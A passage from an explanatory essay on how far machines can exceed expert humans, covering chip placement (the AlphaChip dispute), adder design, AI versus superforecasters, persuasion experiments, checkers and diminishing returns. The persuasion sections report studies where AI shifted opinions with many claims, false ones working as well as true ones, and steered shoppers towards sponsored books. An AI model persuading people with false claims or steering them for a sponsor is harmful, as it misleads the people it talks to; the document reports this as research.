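An exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, ignoring constant factors. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. If it needed a million times as many operations as Strassen's method on a very small matrix, it would catch up only on matrices with about 58 billion rows, each with more than 10<sup>21</sup> entries. The real constants may be far worse. Zadeh also notes that the exponent alone isn't enough to tell at what size a method becomes worth using.

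The limit for matrices of ordinary size is a separate question. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) pointed out that nobody had fully solved even the three-by-three case. A real computer's speed also depends on how quickly it moves numbers in and out of memory, which a count of multiplications does not measure.

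## How much better than engineers' work can a chip design be?

How fast a computer multiplies matrices depends on its chip as well as its algorithm. Chips can improve in at least three ways, and each may have a very different amount of room left to improve. Factories can fit more transistors, the tiny switches that make up every circuit, on a chip. Engineers can arrange the parts of a given circuit better, so that signals travel shorter distances. They can also find a smaller or faster circuit for the same calculation.

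### More researchers for each doubling

The number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up this pace required the 18-fold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in 41 years.

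These figures show how much effort another doubling takes, not how many more doublings physics allows. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* counts about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. It says the next doubling unsurprisingly takes far more people than the first, because each doubling has to add as many transistors as the chip already holds.

Any bound on transistor density has to come from physics. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, which leading factories reached in the early 2020s, each transistor has a square about 70 nanometres wide. Silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so the square is roughly 300 atoms across. Ordinary transistors may never get close to the size of an atom, because current leaks through barriers only a few atoms thick and the chip has to get rid of its heat. The size of an atom is therefore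 like the exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication, a bound that is easy to state but may be far beyond anything people or machines can build.

### Placing the large blocks

Transistor density depends mostly on the factory, but engineers still decide where each part of a circuit goes. The largest parts are *macros*, such as blocks of memory. The space between them holds up to millions of *standard cells*, which are small pieces of logic. Engineers or programs first choose positions for the macros, a step called *macro placement*. Software then places the cells and routes the wires.

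Long wires slow signals and use power. Before routing the wires, software estimates their length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of parts that must connect, then adding the rectangle's width and height. For parts at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The sum of the estimates for all groups is the *half-perimeter wirelength*.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that a Google system produced chip layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". According to the paper, the task took engineers months and had defied automation for five decades.

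The system, which Google later named AlphaChip, places macros one at a time on a grid. After placing the last one, it receives a reward, which is higher when the wires are shorter, the parts less crowded and the expected wire congestion lower. Before starting on a new design, AlphaChip trains on others, including 20 blocks of circuitry from Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's TPU layouts "superhuman", but their margin over human experts' layouts is modest. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip's wires were on average 3.2 per cent shorter than the experts' on 10 blocks of one TPU generation, and 6.2 per cent shorter on 25 blocks of a later one. If these averages cover only the blocks for which Google chose AlphaChip's layout, they overstate its advantage on a typical block.

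A blind comparison in May 2020 avoided that problem. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes how the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final quality, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout most often, with human experts second. The rankings don't show how much better the winners were, and Google hasn't released the blocks for others to test.

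Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design start-up, Ricursive Intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, the investor interviewing them says that four generations of TPU have used AlphaChip. Google depends on these chips, so this is good evidence that the layouts work. It is weaker evidence that they are much better than engineers' layouts, because a company might adopt the tool just to save its engineers time.

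### The dispute over AlphaChip

Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. Google's 2021 paper did not document how skilled the human designers were or how long they worked. Google also compared AlphaChip with *simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s that starts with any layout and changes it at random, mostly keeping improvements but sometimes accepting a worse layout to escape a dead end. Google's version lacked some useful kinds of change. After a team at Google added two more kinds and a better starting layout, annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time.

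Both sides had interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention, and they point out that Markov co-authored the Google team's study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

In September 2023 Nature attached a note to the 2021 paper, warning that it was investigating the performance claims. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors, who quote a Nature editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum resolved none of the major concerns. Nature's decision supports Google's view that the paper should stand, but it doesn't provide a new measurement of anyone's layouts.

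The most detailed measurements outside Google come from Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego. Goldie and colleagues had rejected the group's first study because it skipped pre-training, used 26 parallel processes to collect experience instead of 512, cut training short and tested chips with older, larger transistors. In the 2025 version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), the group addressed most of these objections by starting from Google's own pre-trained model, using 256 processes, doubling the recommended training and adding designs for 7-nanometre technology.

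They tested three open processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies, and ran every layout through the same commercial software to place the cells and route the wires. The table compares the final wirelength at 7 nanometres with that of human experts' layouts. Negative numbers mean shorter wires.

| Design | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | −14% | −25% | −29% |
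| BlackParrot | +36% | +11% | −6% |
| MemPool Group | +11% | +9% | −5% |

In all nine tests, the commercial program's wires were shorter than the experts', by 4 to 29 per cent. AlphaChip's wires were always longer than the commercial program's, and on the two larger designs they were also longer than the experts'. AlphaChip also needed far more computation. For one version of BlackParrot, it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial program.

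Kahng's group probably ran AlphaChip correctly, since their run scored 0.761 (lower is better) on the one test design that Google has made public, and Google's own published run scored 0.787. Annealing scored 0.750 on the same design.

One of the critics' points is now weaker. AlphaChip had used information from a commercial program's initial layout when grouping cells, and the group's first study found that this shortened the wires by up to 10 per cent. With the newer version of AlphaChip, the group found almost no difference, which agrees with a test by Goldie and colleagues.

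The two sides' results may be compatible, because they tested different chips. AlphaChip is trained on TPU blocks, so it may do best on later TPU blocks. Google's blind study also may not have included the commercial program that Kahng's group used. Public results on shared designs would help show whether the findings conflict. A news report in Communications of the ACM says that Google did not supply any when asked, though Goldie and colleagues say they have published results on Ariane and on designs from a 2015 contest.

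In 2026 other researchers were still trying to match the experts. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), from Nanjing University and Huawei, argue that systems like AlphaChip often fall short of experts because they are rewarded mainly for short wires. They collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of one design and broke each into a series of moves. They then trained a program to score the expert's position for a macro above a random legal position. A placement system that learned from these scores produced results comparable to the experts' on that design.

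### Are shorter wires better chips?

Besides short wires, engineers want signals that meet the deadlines set by the chip's clock. *Total negative slack* adds up how late the late signals are. By this measure, the experts in Kahng's tests beat AlphaChip on all nine designs and the commercial program on seven. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, the experts' wires were 40 per cent longer than the commercial program's, but their signals were late by a total of 82 nanoseconds, compared with 146 for the program.

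AlphaChip doesn't calculate lateness when it places macros. Cheng and colleagues took 30 of its layouts for Ariane and compared the score AlphaChip tries to minimise with the results after routing. The score's rank correlation with total lateness was 0.09, which means that in a random pair of these layouts, the one with the lower score has less lateness only about 55 per cent of the time. For wirelength the figure is about 70 per cent. Replying to an earlier version of this test, Goldie and colleagues said that machine learning often uses a training target that is only weakly linked to the real goal. They also objected that the test covered only layouts with low scores. That objection is fair, because correlations tend to shrink when all the cases are similar, but a designer choosing among good layouts faces the same problem.

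Layouts differ much less in power than in wirelength. On BlackParrot at 7 nanometres, AlphaChip's layout had 36 per cent more wire than the experts' but used 2 per cent more power. Its total lateness was about four times as large. The size of the gap between a machine's design and the engineers' therefore depends on which measure we choose.

### Circuits with a known best layout

The commercial program's shorter wires show that the experts' layouts could be improved, but not how much the program's own layouts still could be. To find that out, we need the shortest possible wirelength, which nobody knows for a real circuit. Chang, Cong and colleagues got around this by choosing a wirelength first and then building a circuit for which it was the shortest possible.

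*Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis and colleagues, 2007) describes a way to test placement programs against a layout known to be optimal. The researchers fill a grid with identical square cells and connect only neighbours. A connection's length is measured as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle containing the centres of its cells. For four cells in a two-by-two square, that is 1 + 1 = 2, and no other arrangement of four cells gives a smaller value. Because every connection is as short as possible, the total is too. The researchers then give a placement program the list of connections without the positions and compare its layout with theirs.

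Leading programs at first used 60 to 150 per cent more wire than necessary, or even more. A few years later, the excess had fallen to between 12 and 40 per cent. Someone who compared the early programs only with each other could have thought the best one was nearly perfect.

These circuits are unrealistic because all their cells are the same size, they leave no empty space and they have no long connections. Cong and colleagues built two more realistic sets. One includes long connections, arranged in chains between fixed points. No layout can shorten a chain that never doubles back, because it is already as short as the direct route along the grid. The other set has macros, small cells and empty space. Its reference layouts may be up to 8 per cent longer than the best possible, so the true excess could be a little larger than the table shows.

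| Test circuits | Wire beyond the reference layout |
|---|---|
| Identical cells, short connections | 12–40% |
| Small cells, many long connections | At most 7% |
| Macros, small cells and empty space | 20–251% on average, depending on the program |

The last row is closest to modern chips, and even the best program had substantial room to improve. But these measurements are almost 20 years old, and they tested academic programs, not engineers.

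Kahng's group recently applied a different check, which dates from 1995 and works on a real design. They joined four copies of Google's public Ariane design into one circuit. Placing the copies side by side should take about four times as much wire as one copy, so any wire beyond that is avoidable. AlphaChip used 3.7 per cent more than four times its own single-copy figure, annealing 6.4 per cent more and the human experts 2.8 per cent more. These are minimum estimates of the waste, because a method that wastes the same share of wire on one copy as on four would show no excess. On the single copy, the commercial program used 20 per cent less wire than the experts, so the wire in the experts' layout could be cut by at least that much.

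### Smaller circuits for the same sum

All these programs take the circuit as given. A designer can also look for a different circuit that gives the same answers, and adders are good candidates because chips contain so many of them. Carrying is the hard part of adding two 64-bit binary numbers, because a carry from the lowest position can change the highest.

Designers handle this by dividing the positions into blocks. For each block, the circuit computes whether the block produces a carry by itself and whether it would pass on a carry from below. Two neighbouring blocks together produce a carry if the upper block does, or if the lower block does and the upper one passes it on. The circuit can merge blocks this way, in many different orders, until it has computed every carry.

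Merging one position at a time takes 63 merges, the fewest possible, but each has to wait for the one before. A scheme that Jack Sklansky published in 1960 does many merges at once and finishes in 6 rounds, but needs 192 merges. Marc Snir proved in 1986 that for 64 positions the number of merges plus the number of rounds can't be less than 126, so any six-round design needs at least 120 merges. This bound limits the number of merges but not the area or delay of the finished adder, which also depend on the wires and on how many other merges each result feeds.

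In 2021 Rajarshi Roy and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained PrefixRL to add and remove merges. After each change, design software built the circuit and estimated its area and delay, and PrefixRL earned a reward for improving them. This reward was much closer to the real goal than the measure AlphaChip trained on. PrefixRL's 64-bit adders took up to 30 per cent less area than the best earlier designs with the same delay, and about 25 per cent less than an adder from a leading commercial program.

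Nvidia has used nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI in its Hopper processor. The 25 per cent saving in area applies only to the adders, so the saving for the whole processor is smaller. If adders take up 1 per cent of a chip, shrinking them by a quarter saves 0.25 per cent of its area. The published savings are software estimates for individual adders, not measurements of manufactured chips.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that helped with one of the matrix multiplication records, found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit worked without them. AlphaEvolve's developers gave no figure for the area or power saved. They also reported that the ordinary design software used later in the process had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip may not have gained anything from the discovery.

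Small savings could still add up if machines can search for them cheaply. Genewein and colleagues imagine a future where almost anyone could run such circuit optimisations for a few dollars. Engineers have time to refine only the most important circuits by hand, so the thousands they never revisit may have more room for improvement.

### Which engineers, with which tools?

No engineer designs a modern chip without software, whereas a chess grandmaster plays tournaments unaided. The largest of Kahng's test designs has about 2.5 million cells. Someone placing one cell a second would need about four months of full-time work, and would then have to route the wires. Machines took an enormous lead over unaided people decades ago. The experts in these studies placed only the macros, and software did the rest.

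The experts also had different amounts of time. Those in Kahng's tests, who came from IBM and two universities, took less than 12 hours for each design, while Google's engineers could spend weeks or months on a block. Neither group's results show what the best engineers could achieve with unlimited time and every available program.

If the human baseline is the best layout engineers can get with existing tools, including the commercial program, AlphaChip had no advantage in wirelength in Kahng's tests. On Google's blocks, it did better than both engineers and commercial programs, but only Google has measured by how much.

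The evidence doesn't show whether finished chips could be much better than engineers' designs or only slightly better. The experts' wires could clearly have been shorter and standard adders smaller, in some cases by a quarter or more. But we don't know how much these improvements would reduce power, increase speed or save area in a manufactured chip, and no one has a useful bound on how good the design of a whole chip could be.

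The largest gains may come from changing what the chip does. In 2017 Google's engineers reported that the first TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the general-purpose processors and graphics chips of its day. They had designed it for one kind of calculation and left out much of what the other chips needed. A test in which only the layout can change, and not the circuit, can't detect such an improvement.

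## Where are people already close to the limit?

Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, by their nature leave little room to do better than the best people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting and persuasion are also like this. Theirs is the strongest case that machines can't far exceed us at some tasks, because it is based on the tasks themselves rather than on whether human progress has slowed.

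### Why games may mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor think that games give a false idea of how far machines can pull ahead. In their view, machines dominate chess because people are slow, but most real work needs neither rapid calculation nor fast reactions. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

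Speed explains chess only in part, since a neural network that does no search can play blitz at grandmaster level. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on chess. In many fields, Narayanan and Kapoor write, chance decides so much that irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They make two predictions:

- AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and especially if the humans have simple automated tools.
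- AI will not be able to do so at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest" either.

They add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. An AI that outperformed people only because it was better calibrated, or never tired of arguing, might therefore not prove them wrong. They also describe their picture of the future as the median outcome, not a certainty.

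Here, being close to the limit doesn't depend on how fast people have been improving. If chance causes most of forecasters' remaining errors, they are near the limit even if last year was their best ever.

### The error nobody can remove

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

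If many events each have a true chance of 0.2, the best forecaster says 0.2 every time. The squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 for the fifth of events that happen and 0.2² = 0.04 for the rest, so the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Someone who always says 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.17, so even the cleverest forecaster can beat them by only 0.01.

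For a true chance *q* and a forecast *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part, irreducible error, is 16 times as large here as the second, the forecaster's own mistake.

A gain of 0.01 can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens costs 30 cents, but the event's true chance is 20 per cent. The opposite contract then costs 70 cents and is worth 80. Someone who knows the true chance earns about 14 per cent per bet on average, before fees.

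The argument's bigger weakness is that the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the events are strikes at different factories, and union newsletters show that half of the factories have already settled with their workers. Those factories have almost no chance of a strike, and the others have a chance of 0.4. A forecaster who reads the newsletters expects a score of about 0 on the first group and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on the second.

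| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Always says 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Reads the newsletters, says 0 or 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Knows every outcome in advance | 0 |

Reading the newsletters improves the score by 0.04, four times as much as correcting a forecast from 0.3 to 0.2. So 0.16 was the floor only for people who hadn't read them. Some events will always be down to chance, such as the weather on the day of a close election several months away. But whether people are near the limit depends on how much useful information they leave unread.

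People may leave a lot of room for improvement in forecasting. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls speed and capacity AI's main advantage over human forecasters, and estimates that an AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. The agent built by Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument overlooks that speed can help even when a task doesn't require fast reactions, as in forecasting an election, because a faster forecaster can read more before the deadline.

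### AI against the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

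AI systems appear to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. Earlier that year, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the best AI's score on those questions had been about 50 per cent worse than the superforecasters'.

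The uncertainty is large enough to hide a modest difference in either direction, so "indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the newest systems have answered none of the questions they did. The institute corrects for how hard each set of questions was, but acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises further objections in *Not So Fast*. It says that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals. It also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5 the current price for each market question, and the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

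*The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price by August. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The market price is itself a forecast that a trader with better information could improve, so it does not necessarily mark the lowest achievable error. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on American interest-rate decisions, which would mean that the price was not the limit of accuracy on those questions.

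The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest. A team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answers new questions at the same time as a team of the ten best bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The scores in the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero means the teams did equally well, and negative numbers mean the Pros did better.

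| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual forecasters still have an edge. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring 2026, and four did that summer. In a separate competition that people and bots enter individually, an AI took first place for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville regards such results as closer to exhibition matches, and when many bots enter, one will sometimes win by luck.

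Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has held so far, since no team of bots has beaten the Pros. The test is inexact because the questions also cover subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and company filings. If people are near the limit, the bots' score should now settle close to zero; otherwise it should rise well above zero as the bots improve. The change between the last two seasons is far too small to tell which is happening.

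People are probably not close to the limit in forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander's example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. One example is weak evidence, and some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a pattern. But if the errors do keep falling in the same direction, forecasters could reduce them by adjusting their estimates.

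About a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is *if* a certain party wins an election. The experts told Alexander that AI probably still trails the best superforecasters on these questions. Equal scores on ordinary questions therefore don't show that people and machines have reached the same limit in forecasting as a whole.

### Changing someone's opinion

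In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, discuss it with a person or an AI, and rate it again. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 900 people. GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, and its odds of persuading them were 81 per cent higher than those of humans without such details.

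*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in a much larger 2025 study, covering 19 models and 76,977 people, the number of facts the AI gave mattered most, not the model's size or how well it tailored its message. In another 2025 experiment, chatbots shifted opinions on immigration by 0.203 on average, while a video of a human advocate shifted them by 0.135 (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). But the video lasted a minute at most, and the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so the human had much less chance to make the case.

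*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave human persuaders a better chance. The study recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. Participants in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

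| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best ordinary people, chosen by tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual human who was more persuasive than the AI.

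The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Eight hours of coaching improved their results by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the AI remained about four points ahead. The debaters' small gain from more training was therefore a poor guide to how much room for improvement remained.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Narayanan and Kapoor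 are right that machines can win through speed, but speed mattered here even though nobody needed fast reactions.

When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments also paired strangers who could only type, so a friend, a doctor or a salesperson talking face to face might be more persuasive than the debaters were.

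### Getting someone to act against their interest

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is about actions, and an AI that is good at changing opinions may not be good at changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

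The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and across 15 versions the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Of eight approaches, the fact-heavy one was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. The conversations also mostly affected people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mainly prompting them to act on views they held.

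In the debaters study, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

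Shoppers are another case. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether AI could steer 2,012 people towards sponsored books. In the study, most of the people the AI steered kept their book even after learning what it had been trying to do, so they may not have felt harmed.

None of these experiments tests the second prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study in which an AI asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate of their own accord. Giving away 21 pence is an even weaker test. A proper test would compare how often an AI and a skilled human could talk people into something clearly harmful to them, such as handing over their savings, but an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that.

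Fraudsters persuade some people to hand over their savings, but nobody has measured how much better than a good fraudster anyone could be. Narayanan and Kapoor do not estimate the limit they believe people are near, so their second prediction is untested. The experiments on opinions, however, show that expert humans were well short of the limit in a related task.

### Checkers and short routes

We know the best possible result for some puzzles and games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers (draughts) is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their computers worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached those positions.

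The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to that standard. He lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses came in a 1992 match against Schaeffer's program Chinook, which Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws.

If Tinsley had lost to a perfect player as often as he lost to Chinook, twice in 39 games, and drawn the rest, he would have scored 47 per cent, about 18 Elo points behind. The true gap may be larger, since a perfect player might have found weaknesses that Chinook missed. Tournament games also start from set openings, and the 2007 proof does not settle all of them. But a machine could never have beaten Tinsley by the margins that chess engines achieve against grandmasters unless he had started playing much worse.

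The *travelling-salesman problem* asks for the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. Ten points allow 181,440 routes, and 20 points allow about 60 million billion. In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod had people draw routes on maps of these sizes, and the routes came close to the shortest possible.

Later studies used larger puzzles. With 10 to 20 points, people's routes are about 1 per cent longer than the shortest one, and with 120 points they are about 11 per cent longer. A program that finds the shortest route can therefore shorten people's routes by about 1 per cent on the small puzzles and 10 per cent on the large ones. People can be close to the limit on small versions of a task and well short of it on larger ones.

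### What leaves so little room

Checkers and small route puzzles share several features that help explain why people do so well at them:

- The rules fix a best possible result, and someone has worked out what it is.
- Everything that matters is on the board or the page, so nobody can gain an advantage by finding more information.
- People can get close to the best result with the time and memory they have, so extra speed gains little.
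- Practice gives clear feedback, or the shape of the answer is easy to see. A checkers player soon learns whether a plan worked, and a route that crosses itself looks wrong.

People can be far from a limit even when it is known. For example, experimental error limits how accurate a protein prediction can be shown to be, but human researchers were far from that limit before AlphaFold.

Forecasting and persuasion lack most of these features. Nobody knows the best possible score for forecasting a set of elections, and a forecaster who reads faster can find more evidence. Similarly, a persuader who writes faster can present more evidence in a conversation. So irreducible error can justify a low ceiling only after someone has estimated how much of the remaining error is irreducible.

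One way to make that estimate is to forecast events that can be repeated. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI understands cause and effect, because researchers can replay a saved game many times. If a country loses its capital in 200 of 1,000 replays, the chance is about 0.2, and the best possible score for someone who knows only the saved position is about 0.16. Comparing that figure with the scores of people and machines would show how much each could still improve. Real elections happen only once, so their best possible score has to be estimated with a model that might itself be wrong.

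## What do diminishing returns limit, if not the ceiling?

Diminishing returns limit how fast performance improves and increase the resources each improvement requires, so they help set the practical limit. They affect machines as well as people, and for machines we can often measure those resources in computation.

### Ten times the computation for each step

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much computing power it takes to improve performance in five fields. They collected records of the computing power programs used and how well they performed, then fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. On such a line, every tenfold increase in computing power goes with the same gain in performance.

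| Field | Gain for each tenfold increase | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on the GDT scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil drilling | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Two of these results rest on little data. The protein figure comes from five programs, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers reviewed reported how much computing power was used. The oil figure comes from one company, BP, and allows for drillers using up the easiest sites first. With a fixed amount of computing power, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year, so the company needed about ten times as much computing power every three years to keep the rate from falling.

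The last column doesn't show how much of the progress computation caused. Programmers found better methods during the same years, so fitting a line to computing power alone attributes some of their work to computation. Thompson and colleagues mention a study in which a modern chess program reached Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer. They argue that computation does cause the gains, because engineers in these fields routinely test whether more of it helps. Those tests show that it helps, but not that it accounts for 88 per cent of the progress in chess.

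Gains of this kind are affordable only while computation keeps getting cheaper. The American weather agency's computing power grew by 48 per cent a year, or tenfold about every six years. Its three-day temperature forecasts were off by an average of 3 degrees Fahrenheit in 2017. Cutting that to 2 degrees would take a thousand times as much computation, which the agency would have after about 18 years at the old pace. If chips stopped improving, it would have to pay roughly a thousand times as much to get that computation.

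Machines can still gain a large lead over humans despite such steep costs. Suppose a chess program costs £1 a game to run at the human champion's level, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 242 Elo points.

| Cost per game | Lead over the champion | Expected score per game |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| £10 | 242 | 0.80 |
| £100 | 484 | 0.94 |
| £1,000 | 726 | 0.98 |

The last £900 raises the expected score by only 0.04, but by then the program wins about 65 points for each one it loses.

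In the 2018 posts on the CITP blog, Felten used chess to estimate how fast machines could improve by designing their successors. Computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but chess engines' ratings had risen only linearly. If designing machines works like chess, a machine that becomes ten times as intelligent gets only a fixed amount better at designing its successor. Machine intelligence after time *T* then grows roughly as *T* log *T*, so it rises 20-fold between *T* = 10 and *T* = 100, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

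Felten found this very plausible but admitted that nobody knows whether machine design works that way. The argument also depends on the choice of scale, since the same chess programs improved exponentially on Felten's own ExpElo scale. *T* log *T* has no upper limit, so even if Felten is right, machines could end up far ahead of people, though it would take them longer.

### When the researchers get better too

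Felten's argument concerns a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI. Economists have a standard equation for research that helps to show when such a loop speeds up. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and the philosopher Toby Ord applies it to AI in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In one form it is

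growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

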